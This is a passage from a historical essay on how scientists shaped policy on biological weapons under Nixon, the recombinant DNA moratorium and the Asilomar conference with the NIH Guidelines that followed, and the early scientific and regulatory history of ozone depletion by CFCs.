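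Meselson's group delivered the petition in February 1967. Documents Mauroni collected show that the White House considered a statement, though Primack and von Hippel thought Johnson had ignored the petition. Hornig reported that the petitioners had thought responsibly about the problem and were not just attacking the war. The White House drafted a promise not to use chemical or biological weapons first, exempting tear gas and herbicides, and the State Department agreed to it with a small change. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected that the president should keep his options open. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, sided with them in May, and the proposal went no further.

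### The sheep deaths and the war in Vietnam

On 13 March 1968 nerve gas from an Army test drifted off the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Within three days more than 6,000 sheep were dead, some of them grazing as far as 45 miles away. The Army at first denied that it had been testing, then admitted the truth in stages over fourteen months and paid nearly a million dollars in damages. In February 1969 two television networks broadcast documentaries on chemical and biological warfare.

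Richard McCarthy, a congressman who had seen one of the programmes, learned that the Army planned to send 27,000 tons of poison-gas weapons across the country by rail and dump them at sea. He raised the alarm, and the National Academy of Sciences set up a panel that included Meselson. The panel found that technicians could dismantle the nerve-gas bombs in Colorado, where they were stored. Two days after the panel's report came out in June, the Army agreed to dismantle them there. Four years later Denver's mayor discovered that the work had not begun.

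The dispute over tear gas in Vietnam added to the pressure. Many governments believed that using it in war violated the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons and which the United States had not ratified. Neither the sheep deaths nor the fighting in Vietnam involved germs, but officials and critics discussed chemical and biological weapons together as "CBW", so anger about chemicals led to a review of biological weapons as well.

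### The 1969 review

Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, asked for the review on 30 April 1969. He expected growing criticism of the weapons programmes, according to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001). Meselson briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in closed session also on 30 April, so his briefing cannot have prompted the request. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the study on 28 May.

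Meselson had been Kissinger's neighbour in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He declined a post in the new administration, according to Meselson CBW Archive's *1969*, an index of his letters, but he wrote to Kissinger and to Michael Guhin, who handled the subject on Kissinger's staff. In July he and a colleague helped organise a meeting of scientists, lawyers and disarmament experts, and Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, sent its conclusions to Kissinger. Meselson's main contribution to the autumn debate was a 13-page paper on the Geneva Protocol, which Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* dates to September 1969. Primack and von Hippel write that he took no direct part in the official review.

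In the summer of 1969 the president's Science Advisory Committee, again working from inside the government, recommended renouncing offensive biological weapons and destroying the stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, forwarded this advice to Kissinger on 22 October and urged him to publicise any such decision widely, to overcome public cynicism. Days later Kissinger's staff prepared notes for a meeting of senior officials. The State Department published them as *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The notes record general agreement on keeping only defensive research and call the idea of deterring or retaliating with biological weapons "doubtful at best".

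On 17 November Kissinger sent Nixon four options, from keeping a full arsenal to keeping only defensive research. For the defensive option he listed these arguments:

- nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack;
- commanders could not be sure of controlling germs or of their effects;
- using them first could escalate a war and would break international law in the eyes of most countries;
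- research alone would protect the country against technological surprise.

Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported this option, and Kissinger recommended it. The next day, Nixon told the National Security Council that this was a subject "about which we have little real knowledge".

The decision appears in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). Nixon renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, asked for plans to dispose of the stocks, and endorsed the aims of a treaty that Britain had proposed. He limited research to defence, but allowed work on offensive uses needed to design defences. He kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation, but promised not to use them first. That promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides.

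### Toxins

Nixon's announcement left out toxins, the poisons that organisms make. Toxins can't multiply as germs can, and chemists can in principle make some of them without the organism. Guhin recommended treating toxins as chemicals, which would have allowed the Army to keep them, and DuBridge agreed. The Defense Department wanted to keep researching how to synthesize them, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to be free to stockpile them however they were made.

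On 20 January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper, *What Policy for Toxins?* (Meselson 1970), which recommended putting toxins in the same category as biological weapons. In his covering letter he wrote that the United States "would lose nothing of important value". In February Nixon renounced all toxin weapons, including synthetic ones. According to Primack and von Hippel, this went further than any of his government advisers had recommended.

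In the introduction to an interview with Meselson, Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits the toxin decision to him alone. That decision is the best evidence of his personal influence, because his advice differed from the officials' and Nixon's decision matched his. But the officials were also divided. The *New York Times* had reported a disagreement among agencies over toxins, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Renouncing toxins also meant giving up little, since the Joint Chiefs thought only one of those in the programme was worth developing further.

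### The scientists' share

In their petition, the scientists asked for a White House review and got one two years later. They also asked for a promise not to start chemical or biological warfare. Nixon went further on biological weapons, which the armed forces hardly valued, by giving them up altogether. But in 1969 he refused the scientists' request to end the use of tear gas and herbicides against people and crops in Vietnam, where the armed forces were using these chemicals every day.

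Scientists later had more success on herbicides. Meselson led a commission that studied the spraying in Vietnam and showed the White House its findings before publishing them in December 1970. A few days before publication, the administration announced that it would phase out the spraying, though by then American forces had sprayed almost a tenth of South Vietnam.

This pattern fits the view that governments accept rules that require them to give up little. According to Kissinger's notes, the United States could quickly resume production if it kept its research base and its factory in readiness. Meselson recalled in an interview with Rezek that Nixon had little hesitation once the matter reached him. Political credit also mattered. Wampler cites the diary of H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, which records Nixon boasting that Johnson could not have achieved this.

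Some writers think the stated military reasons for the renunciation were partly a cover. In *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Tucker notes that secret American trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale. He finds it plausible that defence planners feared poorer countries would adopt biological weapons as a cheap answer to nuclear weapons. On this reading, Nixon's renunciation was a deliberately misleading signal that the weapons were not worth having. Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer, also rejects the science advisers' assessment, arguing that military tests could easily have settled their doubts about the weapons' effectiveness.

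Meselson argued that even a very deadly weapon can be a bad choice for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, particularly if using it teaches others to copy it. Kissinger did not include this argument in the reasons about biological weapons that he gave Nixon on 17 November. If fear of a cheap weapon drove the decision, officials left that fear out of the paper.

Kissinger did include the doubts about control and effectiveness, which match the Science Advisory Committee's 1966 analysis. This is good evidence that scientists inside the government shaped the case for renunciation, although Laird's department reached the same recommendation. The nuclear argument was too obvious to credit to anyone in particular.

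The failure of 1967 helps to show the limits of the scientists' influence. The advisers and petitioners had made their case by then, but the Joint Chiefs defeated it with McNamara's help. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs still objected, but Laird, then Secretary of Defense, opposed them. Nixon had no stake in a build-up that his predecessors had overseen, and a Senate committee had voted that summer to cut all money for developing offensive chemical and biological weapons. Without Meselson, Laird would probably still have asked for a review and Nixon would probably still have given up germ weapons, though he might well have kept toxins. Without any scientists, the outcome is much less certain, since the publicity that worried Laird came partly from their campaign.

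### The treaty and the secret Soviet programme

Kissinger's staff had pointed out that the United States could support Britain's proposed treaty only if it gave up its own offensive work. The Soviet Union at first wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together, but agreed in 1971 to deal with biological weapons separately. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins except for peaceful or protective purposes.

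The treaty has no inspectors. Kissinger had told Nixon that the British draft relied on the United Nations to investigate complaints and did not provide for on-site checks. Under the final text, a member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the kind of veto that Baruch's plan for atomic energy would have ruled out.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its secret programme, partly through a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who left for the United States in 1992, later wrote that Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biologist, had persuaded the leadership to use new discoveries in genetics for weapons. The Soviet government, which also had nuclear weapons, evidently did not accept the American argument that biological weapons added nothing to a nuclear arsenal.

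In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in the 1980s Meselson considered that explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992, and Meselson took a team to the city that year. In 1994 they showed in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. American intelligence agencies had correctly suspected the laboratory, but because outsiders had no right to inspect the site, they had argued about the outbreak for more than a decade.

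The United States also had trouble enforcing its own decision. In 1975 a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, questioned Richard Helms, a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), about toxins the agency had kept despite Nixon's order. Helms confirmed that he had known about the order. According to Wampler, the CIA's stock also included 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler suggests that these revelations helped motivate the Soviet programme, but it was already expanding by 1975, so they can only have reinforced existing suspicions.

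Defensive research makes cheating hard to identify, because laboratories may study an agent in similar ways whether they want to use it or protect people from it. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added monitoring to the treaty. The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001 because the Bush administration doubted that it would catch violators and feared that inspections would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets.

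## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to put genes from toads and flies into bacteria, which copied the foreign genes each time they divided. In July 1974 eleven leading American biologists, some of whom had invented the technique, asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until the dangers had been assessed. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on how to resume the work. The following year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, issued rules based on their plan.

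The molecular biologists wanted to restrict their own work, so they needed only one another and their main funder to agree, whereas the critics of biological weapons had needed a president. This made a rule easier to get, but it also led to the main complaint against the biologists, that people with a stake in the research decided how dangerous it was.

### Gene splicing and its dangers

To splice genes, biologists needed to cut DNA and get it into a living cell. They cut it with restriction enzymes, bacterial proteins that sever DNA only at particular sequences. One of these, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it cuts can join, even if they come from unrelated species. To carry a gene into a cell, biologists often used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from a bacterium's chromosome. They cut the ring open, inserted the gene, closed the ring and let a bacterium take it up.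 As the bacterium multiplied, it copied the gene, a process called cloning.

The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which lives in the human gut and can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Biologists worried that an altered strain might escape and spread resistance to antibiotics, make a poison inside people, or carry cancer genes into them.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was the first to face the problem. In 1971 his laboratory was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some early polio vaccine. His graduate student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the virus's DNA would multiply in *E. coli*. When she described the plan at a summer course, one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues, including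 the virologist David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They thought the chance of harm was small but could not say it was zero, and Berg put off inserting the DNA into *E. coli*. Pollack later admitted that it was easier for him to worry because his own career did not depend on such experiments. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces both the fear and the excitement about the new technique to experiments by Mertz and another of Berg's students, John Morrow.

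Laboratory habits gave some grounds for concern. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that researchers handled viruses on open benches and drew up cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged glass tubes. Many were biochemists with little training in handling germs. In January 1973 Berg organised a first, less famous conference at Asilomar on viruses that cause tumours in animals. The participants found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people, but they argued over how much risk was acceptable. Francis Black of Yale said that controlling cancer might justify five or ten deaths. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, replied that those who died might have had no part in the work.

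### The halt of 1974

In June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described his work with Stanley Cohen of Stanford at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. They had used EcoRI to join two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. A smaller majority voted to publish the request, which appeared in *Science* that September.

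The Academy asked Berg to lead the study. He invited six colleagues, including Baltimore and Watson, to MIT for one day in April 1974. Three months later they and four others, among them Boyer and Cohen, published their proposals. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- building plasmids that would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that such strains did not already have;
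- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses' DNA.

The committee asked only for careful thought before anyone cloned ordinary animal DNA. According to Baltimore, its members thought that the case against those experiments was vaguer and that a strong line would make the whole letter harder to accept. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

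The letter angered some biologists. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, thought it had banned his long-standing research, because *Nature* had accidentally left a word out of the printed version. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama wanted tighter limits. He pledged to stop his own experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memo on the risks.

By every account, scientists kept to this moratorium. Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone did. Much of the testimony comes from the organisers, and nobody was inspecting laboratories, but no historian has found a breach that would disprove this claim.

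Leo Szilard had failed to get a similar agreement on uranium research in 1939, when the Paris group refused to withhold its results. Berg's request had the backing of the National Academy, whereas Szilard's had come from two refugees, and the signers of Berg's were giving up their own experiments. The halt covered only part of the field, and a meeting to reconsider it was already planned, so a laboratory that complied expected to lose only months. There was no war, and companies had not yet learned the technique. A longer halt would have been harder to maintain because, by Berg's account, the new enzymes had made gene splicing easy enough for a high-school class.

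### The meeting at Asilomar

Berg chose the participants, about 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries. Nearly all were biologists, though a few lawyers spoke. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the conference ended. Baltimore opened it on 24 February 1975 by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of recombinant DNA in weapons. He also warned the participants that if they could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

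Three working groups offered very different proposals. The plasmid group had written a long and strict classification of experiments. The virus group, which had misunderstood the schedule, wrote two pages after arriving and recommended that most work go ahead under existing rules for cancer viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis of NIH, dissented because he wanted researchers to wait for safer bacteria and carriers before cloning DNA from animal viruses, and the group moved towards his view the next day. The third group put cloning random fragments of animal DNA in its highest class of hazard, which dismayed researchers who had no access to the few laboratories secure enough for such work.

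Anderson asked for a show of hands from members of the plasmid group who had experience with germs that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted to having too little. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, demanded an end to the halt, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone believed the work was completely safe. He then led a session on bacteria and carriers so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. That night some of the participants worked out a safer carrier on paper.

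On the third evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor from Indiana, explained how courts might hold scientists liable if an experiment injured someone. He added that the Secretary of Labor might set safety rules for their laboratories. Berg thought this session changed the outcome, because even the participants who saw little danger realised they could not leave without making recommendations.

The organising committee wrote a draft overnight. Its members had planned to avoid a vote because they expected to lose, but participants insisted on votes the next morning. Only four or five people opposed the draft in the final vote, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen said he could not support wording he had not seen. Robert Sinsheimer, a participant who favoured more caution, later complained that the published report differed in important ways from the draft he had voted on.

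### Matching containment to risk

Participants reached agreement once the organisers asked how securely a researcher should do each experiment, rather than whether gene splicing was safe, which nobody could answer. The central principle of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers defined four levels of risk and assigned precautions to each. They judged a few experiments, such as cloning genes for toxins, too dangerous to attempt for the time being.

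This approach let most people return to work. Researchers could also move an experiment up or down the scale as they learned more, without reopening the argument about whether to permit it. The organisers asked for the strictest precautions at the beginning. They considered weakened bacteria the most important barrier and expected that better strains could make up for simpler buildings, which gave biologists a reason to develop them.

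NIH turned the scheme into detailed rules, the *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the two scales in the final version.

| Level | What it meant |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice for working with microbes |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as avoiding procedures that release droplets into the air |
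| P3 | Air pressure kept lower inside the laboratory than outside, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous germs |
| EK1 | K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the human gut |
| EK2 | K-12 altered so that on average about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
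| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had confirmed by feeding it to animals |

The P levels measured physical containment and the EK levels biological containment, and each experiment had to meet a minimum on both scales. Under the 1976 rules, a researcher who wanted to clone random fragments of mouse DNA in *E. coli* needed a P3 laboratory and EK2 bacteria. Asilomar's organisers had worried about such experiments because the DNA of warm-blooded animals might contain hidden viruses. For human DNA, the researcher needed either EK3 bacteria in a P3 laboratory or EK2 bacteria in a P4 laboratory, so a safer strain could make up for a less secure laboratory. By 1980 a researcher could do either experiment on a normal laboratory bench (P1) with ordinary K-12.

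### How the rules gained force

The new NIH advisory committee first met the day after the conference and adopted the organisers' draft as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Officials have rarely adopted a group of experts' proposals so fully.

The permanent rules took another sixteen months. In July 1975 the committee approved a draft with weaker precautions, and 48 biologists led by Richard Goldstein of Harvard Medical School protested that it fell well below the standards their colleagues thought necessary. The committee then compared three versions and wrote a stricter one. After public hearings, NIH issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976. The protest shows that biologists were arguing over how strict the rules should be, not only defending their freedom.

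The Guidelines were a condition of funding and carried no criminal penalties. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a MIRI case study, Baltimore estimated that NIH then provided more than 90 percent of the money for such research. Two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, also required compliance. A university biologist who ignored the rules therefore risked losing almost all their funding.

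Companies were free to ignore the Guidelines, and many critics expected them to. Baltimore and Berg both told Grace that companies obeyed them, and Berg thought they did so more carefully than universities. He reasoned that companies had plants in residential areas and feared that neighbours would picket or close them. They could also afford secure laboratories. Both men had a stake in the system's reputation, and Grace does not cite inspection records, so their testimony supports the claim that companies committed no conspicuous violations more strongly than the claim that they committed none. In any case, companies did little gene splicing at first. Berg recalled that for five or ten years most of them had nobody who understood the technique, and his department taught it to industrial scientists.

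### The halt in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a special laboratory for this research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A local weekly publicised the plan, and the city council held two crowded hearings that summer, where Singer defended the NIH rules. Science for the People, an activist group of scientists who opposed leaving the decision to researchers, reported in its *Current Opinion* that the council voted 5 to 4 on 7 July for a three-month halt to all P3 and P4 work. The council also set up a citizens' panel, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

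Some people urged the city manager, James Sullivan, to fill the board with supporters and opponents of the research. He did not, and he explained why in his letter to the council (Sullivan, 1976). According to the newspaper Cambridge Day, the members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a physician and a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company. None had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides like a jury. According to *Testing 'God's Law'* in The Harvard Crimson, they heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for 25 hours.

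The board decided unanimously that the research could proceed under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. According to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, Mayor Alfred Vellucci tried to extend the halt by 90 days but got only 30. In February 1977 the council adopted nearly all the recommendations without dissent, and Vellucci voted for them. The Cambridge ordinance required researchers in the city to follow the NIH Guidelines and added local conditions, such as a manual of safety procedures. The Guidelines had been a condition of funding, but in Cambridge they were now law regardless of who paid for the research.

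This result was awkward for scientists who thought outsiders could not be trusted with the question. People with no background in biology had mastered the arguments in a few months and reached almost the same answer as the experts, although they started from rules the experts had written.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress were also drafting bills that would have turned the Guidelines into law or gone further. Berg recalled an Arkansas senator who admitted that he did not understand the science, called it the most dangerous work ever undertaken in the country and recommended prohibiting it. Berg, Singer and other prominent biologists spent much of 1977 lobbying and testifying against federal legislation. In a letter quoted by the magazine Distillations, Berg told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Congress never passed such a bill.

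Berg came to think that scientists' arguments had mattered less than money. In an interview that Grace quotes, he said that concern in Congress vanished once Genentech had shown that gene splicing would be an industry and had sold shares to the public. The dates only partly support him. Boyer and his partner founded the company in April 1976, before the debate in Congress began, and it first sold shares in October 1980, two years after the bills had failed. Its announcement in September 1978 that bacteria had made human insulin fits his account better. The biologists' lobbying, new evidence of safety and the existence of working rules probably all contributed, but no source separates their effects.

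The scientists had more obvious influence over who wrote the rules than over whether there would be rules. Once the public had heard of the research, some government body was likely to regulate it, but the public heard of it because biologists published their worries. If the participants at the 1973 meeting had kept quiet, regulation would probably have come later, perhaps after an accident or a newspaper exposé, and from people who trusted biologists less.

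### Evidence of safety and looser rules

Biologists used the time to test whether their fears were justified. In 1977, at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists concluded that researchers were very unlikely to accidentally make E. coli K-12 dangerous. Biologists also found that animal genes contain interruptions that a cell must edit out before it can use the genes. Bacteria cannot do this, so most animal genes do nothing harmful in them. Later work showed that microbes often take up foreign DNA in nature.

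NIH first cut the rules substantially at the end of 1978 and kept amending them for decades. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had performed millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. They added that most such work was by then unregulated and that good high schools taught it. In 2019 NIH stopped requiring researchers to register human gene therapy trials with it, because other agencies already collected much of the same information.

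NIH started with strict rules and relaxed them as the evidence came in, as the scientists had asked. This is one of the best features of the case, because officials often keep a precaution after the reason for it has gone, or wait for a disaster before imposing one. As a funder, NIH could also change its rules more easily than a legislature, which would have had to amend a statute each time. This flexibility would have been a weakness if NIH had relaxed the rules to please researchers, and critics pointed out that NIH both promoted the research and policed it.

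### Was it a success?

Berg and Singer defended the process, arguing that openness had won public trust and that scientists had avoided restrictive national legislation. Watson thought the whole episode had been unnecessary. According to Distillations, he called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" that should shame scientists.

Grace reached a more qualified conclusion. The organisers achieved their immediate aims, because the halt held, the meeting produced recommendations and laboratories followed them. Asilomar also spread better safety habits among biologists who had never learned to handle germs. But because the feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, the case provides little evidence of whether the precautions would have prevented a disaster. The weakened bacteria proved hardier than their makers had believed. Grace also pointed out that halving the number of escapes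 would help a great deal against a germ that causes stomach aches but hardly at all against one that could destroy civilisation, because a single escape would be enough.

She also doubts that the participants would have halted much of their field if the evidence had been more worrying but still uncertain. Some believed that nobody should ever restrict science, and many mainly wanted to keep outside regulators away. Berg noticed that colleagues readily saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. The halt succeeded, but it was a weak test of restraint because it lasted only months and each laboratory gave up only a few experiments.

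### The case against self-regulation

On the third day of the conference, participants received an open letter from Science for the People. Its signers, who included the bacterial geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the technique alone and wanted the halt to continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

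Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, developed this criticism, and Grace quotes him at length. He argued that Asilomar's participants considered only the experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and deliberate misuse. Most came from fields that stood to benefit, few worked in public health, and none represented environmental interests. He thought the organisers could have held a broader conference but were afraid of losing control of the issue. They refused, for example, to publish the plasmid group's full report in case readers took it for a dissenting opinion.

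The historian Susan Wright made a related charge in *Molecular Politics*. She argued that biologists defined the danger as laboratory accidents, which turned a political question into a technical one that only they could answer. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biology, is more concerned with how people later interpreted the meeting. He argues that its admirers teach that scientists should decide which risks are real and that lawmakers should wait to hear from them.

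Cohen and Boyer criticised the meeting from the opposite side. Cohen described an almost religious fervour in which people who doubted the dangers were afraid to say so. If he was right, the near-unanimous vote made agreement look stronger than it was and is poor evidence that biologists as a whole believed in the risk.

Berg and Singer replied that they had left out ethics on purpose, because there was too little time and the applications were still remote. Berg and Baltimore thought the conference succeeded because it kept to questions that scientists could answer. They contrasted it with the debate over human embryonic stem cells, in which similar meetings failed because people disagreed about when life begins. Their argument is a good defence of Asilomar as a way to write laboratory safety rules, but it does little to justify treating those rules as an answer to everything people feared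 about genetic engineering. AI researchers took up far broader questions when they met at the same centre in 2017 to draw up the Asilomar AI Principles.

Excluding weapons from the discussion looks worse in hindsight. At the end of the meeting, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The secret Soviet weapons programme was already growing, though discussing weapons at Asilomar would probably not have stopped it. One working group did warn about military uses in its report and recommend an international ban. Baltimore told Grace in 2015 that natural germs were still more promising as weapons than engineered ones, and that concern about engineered germs had probably drawn attention away from natural ones.

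Berg thought the scientists' independence from industry had been crucial. Grace quotes a 2008 article in which he advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to find common cause with the public on regulation as early as possible, warning that it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. Companies did behave well over recombinant DNA, but they were accepting rules that public scientists had already written. Nobody knows whether company scientists would have written such rules, or halted their own work to make time for them.

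### Replacing the Guidelines

In February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, about 300 people met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The topics included artificial intelligence, synthetic cells, and biological weapons, which Baltimore had excluded in 1975. The meeting produced nothing comparable to the 1975 guidelines, and no single funder had as much influence over biotechnology as NIH once had.

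NIH began its own review that September, and in August 2026 it published a draft policy to replace the fifty-year-old Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including unaltered germs and toxins, and to reduce paperwork for low-risk work. The 1976 rules applied only to recombinant DNA, so a researcher could need permission for a harmless spliced gene but not for a dangerous natural virus. Debate over the riskiest experiments, those that make pathogens more dangerous, has proceeded separately.

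Enforcement would still depend on grants. An institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its research, whoever pays for it. NIH asked the public how to encourage institutions that take none to comply voluntarily. Critics of the original rules had worried about the same gap. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. The agency's web page on *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still described the policy as a draft in early September, and NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final version for that autumn. It would take effect six months after publication, and until then the Guidelines remain in force.

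## Ozone science and the ban on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later in air conditioners, spray cans and foam, because they do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that this stability would let the gases drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. In 1987 governments agreed to halve CFC use within about a decade, and in 1990 they agreed to end it.

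The biologists at Asilomar had restricted their own experiments. Molina and Rowland had no such control over CFCs, because chemical companies made them, and the largest producer was the American firm DuPont. Any influence the two chemists had came from their authority as experts, and scholars disagree about how much influence that gave them.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise damage crops and cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

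In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected CFCs in the air with an instrument he had designed himself. According to Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Lovelock assumed that they were harmless and valued them mainly as a way to show what his instrument could do. Rowland wondered where the gases eventually went, and he and Molina worked out the answer in steps:

1. Nothing near the ground removes CFCs. Rain does not dissolve them, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere does not break them.
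2. The gases therefore build up, and over the years air currents carry them into the stratosphere.
3. Above most of the ozone, they meet short-wave ultraviolet light, which splits off a chlorine atom.
4. The chlorine atom destroys ozone in a cycle of two reactions.

The cycle is:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, chlorine (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a loose oxygen atom (O), forming another molecule of ordinary oxygen and freeing the chlorine. The chlorine atom repeats this cycle until it ends up in a more stable compound such as hydrogen chloride. By then it has typically destroyed about 100,000 ozone molecules, which is why a gas that makes up less than a billionth of the air can damage the ozone layer.

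Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. Chlorine in the stratosphere would therefore keep rising for years after factories stopped making CFCs, and if governments waited for visible damage before acting, the damage would continue for decades. But in 1974 nobody had measured any loss of ozone. The case against CFCs was a calculation from laboratory measurements, and the companies that made them called it a hypothesis.

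### The American spray-can ban

The paper appeared in *Nature* in June 1974 and attracted little notice until it was presented at an American Chemical Society meeting in September. *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann 2002) describes Rowland as one of a few "advocacy scientists" who combined scientific judgements with political demands. His first demand was a ban on CFCs in spray cans. Many colleagues considered him an extremist into the early 1980s. In 1975, DuPont advertised that it would stop producing CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone.

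A U.S. federal task force said in 1975 that it would restrict CFCs unless the National Academy of Sciences found reason not to. The Academy's report in September 1976 supported Molina and Rowland's theory and estimated an eventual ozone loss of about 7 percent. Regulators announced their plans within weeks, and in March 1978 they banned CFCs in spray cans, with few exceptions. Consumers had already begun to abandon CFC sprays, and the floor-wax maker S. C. Johnson had dropped them in 1975. Switching was easy because other propellants and pump sprays were cheap.

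European governments had the same research and did much less. In 1980 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, froze its capacity to produce CFCs and required a 30 percent cut in their use in sprays from the 1976 level. The freeze cost companies little, since their plants were running well below capacity.

The American ban did not cover refrigeration, foam or the cleaning of electronic parts, and growth in these uses gradually offset the drop in CFC use from sprays. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, but the Reagan administration let the plan lapse. Meanwhile, predictions of ozone loss became less alarming as chemists revised their reaction rates. The Academy's estimate of eventual loss rose to about 16 percent in 1979, then fell to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. DuPont had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s,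 according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, but it also let that research lapse.

### Vienna, the ozone hole and Montreal

In March 1985 twenty countries and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to do research and exchange information but set no limits on any chemical. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted others to adopt their restrictions on aerosol sprays, while the Community had wanted others to adopt its cap on production capacity.

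Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that the ozone above their station fell sharply every southern spring. The October average had dropped by roughly 40 percent since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted a comparable drop. NASA satellite data soon confirmed that the thinning covered an area about the size of Antarctica. According to Grundmann, Rowland was the first to call it a hole.

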